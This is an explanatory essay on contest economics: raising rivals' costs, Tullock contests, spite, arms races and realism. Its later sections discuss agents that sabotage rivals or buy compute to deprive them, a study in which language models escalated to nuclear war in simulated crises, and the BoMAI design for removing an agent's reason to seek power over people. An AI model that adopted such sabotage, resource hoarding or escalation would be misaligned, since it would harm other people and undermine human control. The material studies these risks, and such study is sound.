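A firm can harm all its rivals at once by raising the price of something they need. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses an industry with one dominant firm and many small competitors. Each small firm takes the market price as given and expands production until making one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.

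Suppose the dominant firm sells 100 units at a price of 10 and an average cost of 8, for a profit of 200. It then agrees to an industry-wide wage increase that adds 0.50 to its own cost per unit but 2 to its rivals', because they use more labour. At a price of 10, the rivals now lose money on some of their units, so they cut production. With less on sale, the price rises, say to 11. If the dominant firm still sells 100 units, its profit rises to 100 × (11 − 8.50) = 250, even though its own costs have gone up.

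For the strategy to work, the price at the firm's original output must generally rise by more than the firm's average cost. This is more likely when rivals cut back sharply and buyers have no good alternative. If buyers would leave at any higher price, the strategy fails. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, add that the rivals' profits can also rise if the higher price more than makes up for their higher costs. The strategy then looks more like collusion than predation.

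The wage example follows the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which a large coal producer allegedly got the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. Other methods cost the firm less. A compulsory product standard may exclude competitors but cost a firm that already meets it almost nothing. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 not to supply power to its rivals, without buying any of that power itself.

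In predatory pricing, an older idea, a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market, then raises its prices to recover the money. The predator loses money at first, usually faster than its victim because it is larger, and it profits only if the rival leaves and stays away long enough. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if every rival stays in business, so the firm doesn't need large reserves and its threats are easier to believe. However, *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, an article in a review published by the Cato Institute, argues that theories about raising rivals' costs are no more valid than the predatory pricing stories they were meant to replace.

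An agent that cares only about winning could accept much larger losses than a firm that cares about profit. In a Tullock contest, an agent with 90 units against a rival's 10 has a 90% chance of winning. Sacrificing ten of its own units to destroy two of the rival's would raise that chance to 90.9%, because it would then have 80 units against 8. The two sides would together lose 12 units for an improvement of less than one percentage point. In a logistic contest, the same sacrifice would reduce the agent's chance, because its lead would shrink from 80 units to 72.

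An agent can raise a rival's costs by accumulating resources. In Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle Predatory Pricing* (2022), Brianna Alderman and Roger Blair discuss a lawsuit in which Ross-Simmons, a hardwood lumber company, accused its larger rival Weyerhaeuser of predatory buying. Predatory buying means buying up an input, or bidding up its price, to drive out competitors who need it. By the same reasoning, an agent whose goal is to increase its probability of winning might buy computing time it has no use for if this leaves its rival with less. Omohundro mentioned this benefit of acquiring resources early.

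### Newcomers and penalties

Removing a rival doesn't help for long if another takes its place. A firm that drives out its competitors and then raises prices makes the market more attractive to newcomers, which is one reason it may struggle to recover the money it lost driving them out. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a similar effect in promotion contests. If a firm is willing to hire from outside, employees gain less by sabotaging their colleagues, because they can't sabotage an applicant they have never met. They can still improve their chances against everyone by doing better work.

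The threat of new firms entering does less to restrain some ways of raising rivals' costs. A product standard or an industry-wide wage also applies to new firms, and Salop and Scheffman note that higher costs can deter some of them from entering.

Penalties can also make sabotage unattractive, but which ones work depends on the agent's goal. A fine discourages an agent that values money, but if the agent cares only about its chance of winning, a fine works only if the money would have helped it win. Disqualification affects the chance of winning directly. Suppose an agent has 90 units against a rival's 10 and can destroy nine of the rival's units, which would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 98.9%. If it automatically loses when a referee finds out, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 9%. Curry and Mongrain, whose work Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss, found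 that contest organisers can strengthen the deterrent by giving a cheat's prize to another contestant, because those who behave well then have a chance of receiving it.

Victims can also defend themselves or retaliate. Laboratory participants often retaliate when they know who sabotaged them, and the prospect of retaliation deters some sabotage, although several rivals retaliating together would be a greater danger to a leader. Defence is expensive. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey in which US firms spent between 8% and 24% of their IT budgets on data security. A rival can't use that money to compete, so a credible threat of sabotage may weaken the rival even if no one carries it out.

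### Harm without a relative goal

The dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's theory wants profit and doesn't care whether anyone else makes more. Its goal is absolute, but it harms its rivals because they sell to the same customers. An agent with an absolute goal has a reason to harm others when they threaten its task or hold something the task requires. For example, an agent told to deliver ten working parts might sabotage another customer's order if the only suitable factory had time for only one order. It might also act against someone who was about to cancel the job.

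These reasons last only as long as the conflict does. If the factory has time for both orders, disrupting the other customer doesn't help the agent get its ten parts, and once the agent has delivered them it has nothing left to protect. A relative goal gives an agent a reason to harm its rival even when they have no other conflict. Suppose the two traders from the earlier example work in separate markets and never affect each other's prices. A power cut at the rival's office doesn't help an agent told to earn 1,000 units. If the agent is told instead to maximize its chance of finishing ahead, a power cut is as useful as a profitable trade, and the agent has reason to consider causing one as long as the rival could still win.

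## How much contestants spend under own-payoff, relative and win-only goals

Two equal agents compete for a prize worth 100 units in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Each has a budget of 200 units, loses whatever it spends and keeps the rest. If each agent wants to maximize its own payoff, each spends 25 units. If each wants its payoff to exceed the other's by as much as possible, each spends 50. If each wants only to maximize its chance of winning, each spends all 200. In all three cases, each agent wins half the time.

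### Where the three amounts come from

By the same formula as before, an agent that spends x against a rival's y gains 100·y/(x + y)² from spending one more unit, at a cost of 1. Since the agents are alike, we can look for a point where both spend the same amount. When y = x, the gain is 100/(4x), which equals the cost of 1 at x = 25. This is the Nash equilibrium, and each agent expects a payoff of 50 − 25 = 25.

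An agent that maximises the difference in payoffs has twice as much at stake, because winning gains it 100 and also stops its rival from gaining 100. One more unit of spending still costs 1 but now brings in 200·y/(x + y)², and the same calculation gives 50 units each. Both expect a payoff of zero, because together they spend 100, the full value of the prize.

Agents with a win-probability goal don't count what they spend, so each uses its whole budget and loses 150 units on average.

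| Goal of both agents | Each spends | Average payoff | Each spends if the prize doubles | Each spends if budgets double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Difference in payoffs | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Probability of winning | 200 | −150 | 200 | 400 |

A smaller prize therefore reduces spending by agents that count what they spend, but not by agents that care only about winning. Larger budgets increase spending only by the agents that care only about winning. If the budgets were only 20 units, all three kinds of agent would spend 20, and an observer couldn't tell them apart.

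An agent can behave like this without ignoring costs completely. Two agents that maximise their own payoff each spend a quarter of what winning is worth to them. If they valued victory itself at 700, on top of the prize of 100, each would spend (100 + 700)/4 = 200.

The goals also differ in whether both agents could gain by agreeing to spend less. Two agents that maximise their own payoff could agree to spend 1 unit each instead of 25. Each would still win half the time and would be 24 units better off. Two agents that care about the difference in payoffs can't both gain from any agreement, because one agent's lead is always the other's deficit. Neither can two agents that care only about winning, because their chances of winning always add up to 1.

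### When the two agents have different goals

Suppose one agent maximises its own payoff minus its rival's, the rival maximises only its own payoff, and each knows the other's goal. In equilibrium, the agent with the relative goal spends 44.4 units and its rival spends 22.2. The agent with the relative goal wins two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 22.2, twice its rival's. Its expected payoff would have been higher, at 25, if both agents had maximised only their own payoffs.

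An agent that maximises its own payoff spends nothing if its rival will spend 100 units or more, the full value of the prize. It therefore loses to an agent with a win-probability goal and a budget of 200. The second agent is certain to win what would otherwise be an even contest because it is indifferent to cost, provided the first agent cares about costs and believes that the second will spend its whole budget.

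An agent that maximises the difference in payoffs also spends nothing against a rival that spends 200. It loses the contest but finishes 100 units ahead, because the winner spent 200 on a prize worth 100. Both agents achieve their goals. The goal of beating the other agent can therefore lead to opposite behaviour, depending on whether it means winning the contest or having more left afterwards.

### Rent dissipation and the number of contestants

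In economics, rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it. A rent here is a gain created by a rule or privilege, such as an exclusive import licence, that firms may spend heavily on lobbying for. In the example, dissipation is 50% when both agents maximise their own payoff, 100% when they maximise the difference between their own payoff and their rival's, and 400% when they care only about winning.

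Early writers on rent-seeking assumed that competing for a rent would use up its whole value, and they used this assumption to estimate what rent-seeking costs society. Tullock criticised the assumption in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) explains that it implicitly treats competition as perfect, whereas a Tullock contest has a limited number of contestants, who spend less because each already has a fair chance of winning.

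When each of n equal contestants maximises its own payoff and r = 1, total spending at the Nash equilibrium is (n − 1)/n of the prize. If each instead maximises its payoff relative to the average of the others' payoffs, total spending equals the prize, however many contestants there are. The table shows total spending for a prize of 100 and budgets of 200 each.

| Number of contestants | Own payoff | Payoff relative to the others' average | Probability of winning |
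|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 75 | 100 | 800 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 2,000 |

Contestants that try to beat the others' average together spend the whole prize, because losing raises the average they are trying to beat. An agent gains 100 if it wins, but if it loses, a rival gains 100, which raises the others' average by 100/(n − 1). The agent therefore behaves like one that maximises its own payoff in a contest for a prize n/(n − 1) times as large. The effect is largest when there are few rivals. It doubles spending with two contestants but adds only 11% with ten, because one rival's win then hardly changes the average. A win-probability goal leads every contestant to spend its whole budget, however many there are.

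Leininger points out that contestants who care only about their own payoff spend as much as those who compare themselves with rivals if the losers have to pay for the winner's prize. Suppose two agents maximise their own payoff and the loser must give the winner 100 units. The gap between winning and losing is then 200, so each spends 50. Hobbes's diffident man likewise arms himself because of what he could lose. An outsider who saw only this spending couldn't tell whether the agents wanted to come out ahead or feared losing what they had.

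### Evolution and spite

Natural selection can produce the same spending without anyone wanting to beat a rival. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, nobody who deviates does better than those who stick to it. In a very large population, an evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium. But *On evolutionarily stable behavior in contests* (Leininger, 2003) showed that the two always differ in a contest. They differ because the number of contestants is limited, so a contestant who deviates can get ahead by making the others worse off.

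Suppose both contestants spend 25 units and one switches to 50. Its expected payoff falls from 25 to 16.7, so a contestant that cared only about its own payoff wouldn't switch. But its rival's payoff falls further, from 25 to 8.3. If the more successful behaviour spreads, spending 50 will replace spending 25. Spending then stays at 50, because changing it would leave a contestant behind its rival. A contestant that went up to 60 would expect to lose 5.5 units while its rival lost 4.5, and one that went down to 40 would expect to earn 4.4 while its rival earned 5.6.

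Biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself to harm another more. In *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2004) found that spite can lead contestants to spend more than the prize is worth. Total spending under evolutionary stability is r times the prize. With two contestants and r = 1.5, each spends 75 units to compete for a prize of 100, and each loses 25 on average. Either could avoid the loss by spending nothing, but its rival would then gain 25 and end up with more.

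Economists often explain this outcome as the result of contestants copying whoever did best. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, finds this implausible when copying leaves people worse off than if they had stayed out. Leininger has a different reservation. He argues that the real stake for two contestants is 200, because in nature whatever one animal takes is no longer available to the others. Relative to that stake, they never spend too much. This is a fair description of animals competing for a fixed supply of food, but it doesn't apply to a prize that an outsider pays for.

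The effect depends on the population being small. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, study strategies that guarantee a player will never do worse than its opponent. In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for something they can't share, and a hawk fights for it while a dove backs down. When the prize is worth 3 and a fight costs 10, the Nash equilibrium is to play hawk 30% of the time. Always playing hawk can lead to heavy losses, but it never leaves a player worse off than its opponent. In their calculations, selection favoured a hawk that appeared in a population of up to 13 animals and disfavoured it in larger ones. They caution that there is little evidence on how aggression varies with population size in nature. Animals in small populations are often related, which tends to make them less aggressive.

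Selection can also act on goals instead of behaviour. In *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, Leininger lets preferences evolve according to how well the contestants who hold them do in two-player contests. Contestants with the surviving preferences place a negative value on the other player's payoff, which leads to the same aggressive spending.

### Less luck and more visibility

Two agents that maximise their own payoff each spend 25·r units, so they spend more when luck matters less. At r = 2 they spend 50 each and expect to gain nothing. At r = 3, if each spent the 75 units the formula gives, each would lose 25 on average, so either would do better to quit. But if one quits, the other can win with a tiny amount, which gives the one that quit a reason to come back. No fixed pair of amounts is stable, so in equilibrium the agents choose how much to spend at random. With n contestants,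 this happens when r exceeds n/(n − 1), a threshold that falls as contestants are added and is about 1.1 for ten.

*From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that in every Tullock contest with r of at least 2, contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth on average, even if they randomise. In the extreme case, the all-pay auction, two bidders competing for a prize worth 100 each bid a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Their combined bids average 100, but exceed 100 half of the time. If each bidder instead maximises the difference between their own payoff and their rival's, they bid between 0 and 200, and their combined bids average 200.

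Spending can also approach the full value of the prize, even at r = 1, if contestants move one after another and can see what earlier ones have spent. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, calculated how much contestants spend when each moves once and maximises its own payoff.

| Number of contestants | Total spent moving at once | Total spent moving in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
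| 3 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 95.9 |

Five contestants moving in sequence spend as much in total as 24 moving at once. An early mover spends more to discourage later ones, but they cut back by less than it adds, so the total rises. Three contestants spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7 units in order of play, compared with 22.2 each when they move at once. Earlier movers earn more than later ones, but letting later movers see what earlier ones spent leaves everyone worse off. Even the first of the three expects a payoff of only 9.6, compared with 11.1 when they move at once.

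The order makes no difference with two equal contestants. It also doesn't matter to agents that care only about winning, because they spend their whole budgets anyway.

### What people spend in the laboratory

Real people usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments with equal contestants and r = 1. In 28 of them, participants overspent by a statistically significant amount, ranging from 10% to 256%. The median was 72%, which would mean spending 43 units instead of 25 in the two-agent example. In some experiments, participants lost money on average.

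In some two-player experiments, people spent very close to half the prize, which is what they would spend if they wanted to maximise the difference in payoffs. Participants spent an average of 100 for a prize of 200 in an experiment by Fonseca, 513 for a prize of 1,000 in one by Abbink and colleagues, and 8.2 for a prize of 16 in one by Herrmann and Orzen. But in the last two experiments the budget was the same size as the prize, so people choosing amounts at random would also have spent about half of it. Only Fonseca's experiment, where the budget was 300, can distinguish random choice from a relative goal, and its average matched the relative goal. Other two-player experiments came much closer to the Nash equilibrium. In the first, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, participants spent 2.24 dollars when the theory predicted 2.

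The effect of group size is harder to reconcile with relative goals. If everyone wanted to beat the average, they would overspend by 100% in groups of two, 33% in groups of four and 12.5% in groups of nine. Lim and colleagues found the opposite trend, with overspending of 30%, 61% and 230%. In the groups of nine, participants together spent almost three times the value of the prize.

Mistakes fit this pattern better. A confused participant who picks at random from the amounts the budget allows will spend half the budget on average, however many rivals there are, while the equilibrium amount shrinks as the group grows. In another experiment, Sheremeta tested this explanation by changing the budget. Four people competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium is 22.5 each. With budgets of 60 they spent 29.3 on average, where random choices would have averaged 30. With budgets of 40 they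 spent 21.0, where random choices would have averaged 20. Participants may also not notice their mistakes, because the losses are small and each round ends in a win or a loss. In the two-agent example, spending 40 against a rival's 25 lowers the expected payoff only from 25 to 21.5.

A wrong guess about the rival can't explain the overspending by itself, however, because an agent that maximises its own payoff in the two-agent example never has reason to spend more than 25, whatever it expects its rival to do. Dislike of risk doesn't explain it either, since it generally makes people spend less. But people may misjudge how much their own spending achieves. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that contestants who overestimate the effect of their effort can together spend more than the prize is worth, although once overconfidence is very strong, further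 increases make them spend less.

Another explanation is that people value winning in itself. After 30 rounds of competing for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants how much they would spend to win a prize worth nothing. More than 40% of them spent something, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more on the real prize. Some may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected them to take part. In *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), when three people moved at once, their spending was consistent with valuing a win at about 1.5 times the prize money. This extra value could also explain the other results if it varied with a player's place in the order of moves, but the paper calls that "too cheap an explanation".

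More direct evidence of relative concerns comes from Mago and colleagues, who estimated that 67% of their participants sought a higher payoff than others in their group and that 51% valued winning in itself. Sheremeta (2016) tested the main explanations against each other in an eight-part experiment and found some support for all of them, but impulsiveness mattered most.

These experiments provide little evidence that people typically have a pure win-probability goal. Such a goal would have led Fonseca's participants to spend their entire budgets, but they spent a third on average, though a few may have spent everything. Cason and colleagues found that two contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing, which makes sense only if they cared about the money.

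How much contestants overspend is less certain than whether they do. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 studies, all from five Western countries. They confirmed that overspending grows with the number of contestants, and found that it is higher when people play only once, as one would expect if experience corrects some mistakes. They also warned that pooling the studies this way falls short of good practice, partly because it can't give more weight to more precise results.

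### Unequal contestants

So far the contestants have been equal, and agents that take their spending into account spend the most in that case. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, analyse a contest in which cheating makes one side's effort δ times as effective as the other's. If both sides maximise their own payoffs, each spends the prize times δ/(1 + δ)². Agents that maximise the difference in payoffs each spend twice as much.

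| Advantage of the stronger side | Its chance of winning | Each spends, own payoff | Each spends, difference in payoffs | Each spends, probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 | 50 | 200 |
| Twice as effective | 67% | 22.2 | 44.4 | 200 |
| Nine times as effective | 90% | 9 | 18 | 200 |

The weaker side cuts back because each unit it spends achieves little, and the stronger side can then spend less too. Economists call the weaker side's response the discouragement effect. A later review by Sheremeta reports that laboratory experiments support it, even though participants overspend.

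With three or more contestants, the weakest may not compete at all. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) calculates each contestant's cost per unit of effort relative to the value it places on the prize. In a contest of three, a contestant drops out if its relative cost is greater than the sum of the other two contestants' relative costs.

An agent with a win-probability goal isn't discouraged in this way. It spends all 200 units for a 10% chance of winning, even if its rival is nine times as effective. It would hold some back only if they were more useful elsewhere, such as in a later round of the same contest.

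## Contests that end and rivalries that do not

An agent that cares only about winning has no use for savings after its last contest, so it spends everything it has. If it must defend its position every year, it also has reason to save. Relative goals can be of either kind. "Finish the month ahead of the rival" is settled for good at the end of the month, whereas "be the leading trader" describes a position the agent could lose on any later day. A contest can also end without a fixed date, as a war does when one side surrenders.

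### Growth, reserves and the value of removing a rival

Suppose the trading agent can pay 10 units for equipment that then earns 1 unit a day but has no resale value. With 30 days left, the purchase adds 20 units to its final total. With 10 days left it breaks even, and with 5 days left it loses 5 units. An agent with an end date therefore stops investing in growth some time before that date, while an agent without one never reaches that point.

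Reserves protect an agent against bad luck in later rounds, so they lose their value as the last round approaches but never become useless in a rivalry that has no last round. An agent with 200 units in reserve and no income would spend all of them on a single contest, but if it had to fight ten, it would spend an average of only 20 on each.

When a contest has an end date, a large enough lead guarantees a win as surely as removing the rival would, and the lead required shrinks as time runs out. If the rival trader can earn at most 250 units in 15 days and 50 in three, any lead above 50 is safe with three days left. Without an end date, a surviving rival gets another chance to take the lead every year. The table shows the probability that an agent never loses first place.

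| Chance of keeping first place each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

An agent that raises its chance of winning a yearly contest from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point in any single year, but its chance of winning fifty years in a row rises by almost 35 points. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 against a rival with 10 units, that increase takes 9,000 more units. Those units are therefore worth far more to an agent that must win fifty times in a row than to one that must win only once.

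Any constant yearly risk of losing makes eventual defeat certain. The agent can keep a good chance of never losing only if its risk keeps shrinking. If the rist starts at 10% and halves every year, the agent has about an 81% chance of leading forever. To halve its risk each year in the same Tullock contest, it would have to roughly double its resources relative to its rival's. Removing the rival would eliminate the risk immediately, provided no newcomer took its place.

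This applies only if a single defeat is final, or if the agent's goal is never to lose. Suppose instead that an agent can win its position back and values each year in first place equally. If it has a 90% chance of leading in any given year, it leads nine years in ten on average. Raising that chance to 99% adds nine percentage points each year, the same gain as in a single contest.

### Why an open end can lower spending

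In the earlier example of a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100, two equal agents that maximise their own payoffs would each spend 25 units, although both would gain by agreeing to spend 1 each. In a single contest the agreement fails, because an agent whose rival spends 1 does best by spending 9, which raises its expected payoff from 49 to 81.

Now suppose they compete for a new prize of 100 every year, and both go back to spending 25 for good if either breaks the agreement. An agent that breaks it gains 32 units that year but loses 24 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if there is always at least a 57% chance that the rivalry will last another year. But if both know which year is the last, neither can punish a breach in that year, so both will break the agreement then. They then have no reason to keep it the year before, and so on back to the start. A known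 end date can therefore raise these agents' spending. An open end doesn't help agents that care only about winning or about the difference in payoffs, since they can't both gain from an agreement.

Spending can also stay low because one side gives up. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) analyse two players who fight a series of battles for one prize. Each player maximises its own payoff and knows the results so far before deciding what to spend on the next battle. If no finite series of victories can win the prize, neither player spends anything.

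In a tug-of-war, the prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of battles ahead. Such a contest can last forever, and raising the required lead makes even the shortest possible contest longer. Deng and colleagues prove that total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize's value, however large the required lead is. If the winner must instead win a set number of battles in a row, total spending approaches the full value of the prize as that number grows. Solving their equations for a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100 gives the following totals.

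| Number required | Tug-of-war (lead of that many battles) | Consecutive wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 78.2 |
| 5 | 63.2 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 94.3 |

The reason is the discouragement effect, which is easiest to see in a best-of-three contest. If the players win one battle each, both have 100 units at stake in the decider. Each spends 25 for an even chance of winning the 100, so reaching the decider is worth 25 to each player. After only one battle, the leader has 75 units at stake, because winning the next battle brings 100 and losing it leads to a decider worth 25. The trailing player has only 25 at stake. The leader spends 14.1 units and the trailing player spends 4.7, for a total of 18.8, compared with 50 in a decider.

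In a tug-of-war the effect is much stronger. A player that leads by one battle wins the next 81% of the time. With a lead of two this rises to 98%, and with a lead of three to 99.98%, even if victory requires a lead of a million. Whoever wins the first battle has about a 91% chance of winning the prize, and the players spend very little on the rest of the contest.

When victory requires ten wins in a row, the winner of the first battle has only a 56% chance of the prize. A single defeat wipes out its progress, so the trailing player still has a reason to fight. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the order of results matters in such a contest. In a tug-of-war or a best-of series, order doesn't matter, so an early win helps for as long as the contest lasts. They prove that players spend nearly the whole value of the prize only when leads are temporary and almost certain to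 change hands. A tug-of-war meets this condition if the required lead is large and the score has some chance of returning to zero after each battle.

Their "iterated incumbency contest" comes closest to a rivalry over standing. One player holds first place until a shock, such as a new technology, forces it to defend its position in a contest tilted in its favour. Whoever holds first place after the last round gets the prize. When there are many rounds and the tilt is strong, spending again approaches the prize's full value. Their examples include Nokia and Kodak, which new technologies dislodged from dominant positions. Spending therefore depends more on how insecure the leader's position is than on how long the rivalry lasts.

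Both players in these models count their spending as a loss, so their combined expected spending never exceeds the value of the prize. An agent that cares only about its probability of winning has no such limit, but it would have to divide its budget among an unknown number of battles.

### When mutual reaction settles and when it runs away

Some rivalries have no prize to win, and each side simply responds to what the other has. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races this way. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his two equations for the arms x and y of two countries:

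dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks of arms change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The constants a and b, which Richardson called "fatigue", measure how much a country's existing arms discourage it from adding more. The constants g and h are grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its neighbour has no arms.

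Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second eventually responds by adding l/b units, and the first responds to that by adding (k/a) × (l/b). If this product is less than 1, which means ab is greater than kl, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and arms levels stabilize. If ab is less than kl, each round is larger and arms levels grow without limit. The table uses a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, with both countries reacting equally strongly.

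| Reaction strength (k = l) | Arms of each country |
|---|---|
| 0 | settle at 10 |
| 0.5 | settle at 20 |
| 0.9 | settle at 100 |
| 1 | grow by 10 a year without limit |
| 1.1 | starting from 20, reach 226 after 10 years and 787 after 20 |

The grievances affect where the race settles but not whether it does. Doubling both would double the levels in the first three rows.

Smith notes that a and b can also stand for how quickly a country moves towards the level of arms it wants. On this reading, k determines what kind of goal the country has. If k = 0, it wants 10 units whatever its neighbour has, which is an absolute goal. If k = 1, it wants a lead of 10 units. Two countries that both want such a lead will arm forever, because they can't both have it. If each wants a lead that grows with the other's stock, the race accelerates.

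Restraint on one side can be enough to stop an arms race. If one country wants one and a half times its neighbour's arms plus 10 units, and the neighbour wants only half of the first country's arms plus 10, they settle at 100 and 60 units. Stability is harder to reach with more rivals. With a reaction strength of 0.6, any two countries would settle, but three would not, because each would be reacting to two others.

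Richardson found support for the model in the exponential growth of military spending by the two opposing alliances between 1908 and 1914. But as Smith points out, pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, could produce the same growth without any reaction to a rival. He reports limited evidence that equations of this kind stay stable over time. They seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and the basic versions have no budget limit.

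### Whether a state can ever have enough power

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that great powers can never safely stop accumulating power. His theory, offensive realism, assumes that states want to survive and that no higher authority protects them. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, identifies two uncertainties behind the argument. A state can't know how much stronger than its neighbours it must be to be safe, and it can't predict what they will be capable of in a decade or two.

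According to *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, Mearsheimer concludes in his 2001 book that states try to increase their share of the world's power and, if they get the chance, will bid for hegemony, an unchallengeable military position. He thinks no state is likely to dominate the whole globe, so he expects the competition to be "perpetual", in a passage quoted by the magazine VQR. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) still treats great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of states.

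Survival is an absolute goal, so Mearsheimer's states resemble Hobbes's diffident man. The argument for seeking power is stronger when a rivalry has no set end, because small differences in yearly risk become large ones over fifty years. A state that is unsure of its yearly risk has a reason to seek more power even if it already looks safe.

Defensive realists, following the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, start from much the same assumptions but think states can have enough power. According to E-International Relations, Waltz holds that the balance of power restrains states from maximising their power and leaves them content once they are secure. If a state's expansion leads others to combine against it, more power may increase its yearly risk. The uncertainty Mearsheimer describes would then also be a reason for caution, because a state that doesn't know how much power is safe might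 acquire too much as easily as too little.

### A simulated nuclear crisis with and without deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

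On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough advantage ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had chosen.

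Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, though the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The win rates below leave out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
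| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed much more than Claude's under deadlines. Payne scored each action on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175, equivalent to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it was 900, which is between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions. Three of Claude's four defeats under deadlines were against GPT-5.2, so Claude probably won less often mainly because GPT-5.2 had become more aggressive.

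In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns before choosing a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

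A losing side with little time left has reason to gamble, so it would be expected to escalate late. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline, but the other half ended earlier in knockouts, so last-minute gambling can't explain every result.

The sample is very small. If a deadline made no difference and the games were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 6% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. Some of Claude's defeats were also GPT-5.2's victories, so the two results are not separate pieces of evidence.

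A larger problem is that the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios. Those without deadlines were about the loyalty of allies or a shift in power between a rising and a declining state. In one game with a deadline, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". In a third, whoever controlled more territory on the last turn won an entire mineral concession. GPT-5.2 might have escalated because of these higher stakes, the invitations to use nuclear weapons, the deadline or some combination.

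Payne acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but he thinks the deadline probably made the difference because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running the same scenarios with and without a deadline would test this. The results show that GPT-5.2's restraint in one set of crises was a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. They can't show how much of the change a deadline alone would cause, or that open-ended rivalries are safer, since Claude escalated just as far without a deadline.

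### Goals that end with the episode

A deadline limits an agent's ambitions only if the agent doesn't care what happens afterwards, and even then it may seize whatever would help before time runs out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical isolation in a theoretical agent, BoMAI, which learns by trial and error to collect rewards. An ordinary agent that learns this way could maximize its rewards by taking control of whatever provides them, which gives it a reason to seek power over people.

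BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards. It chooses actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Power outside the room therefore has no instrumental value to it.

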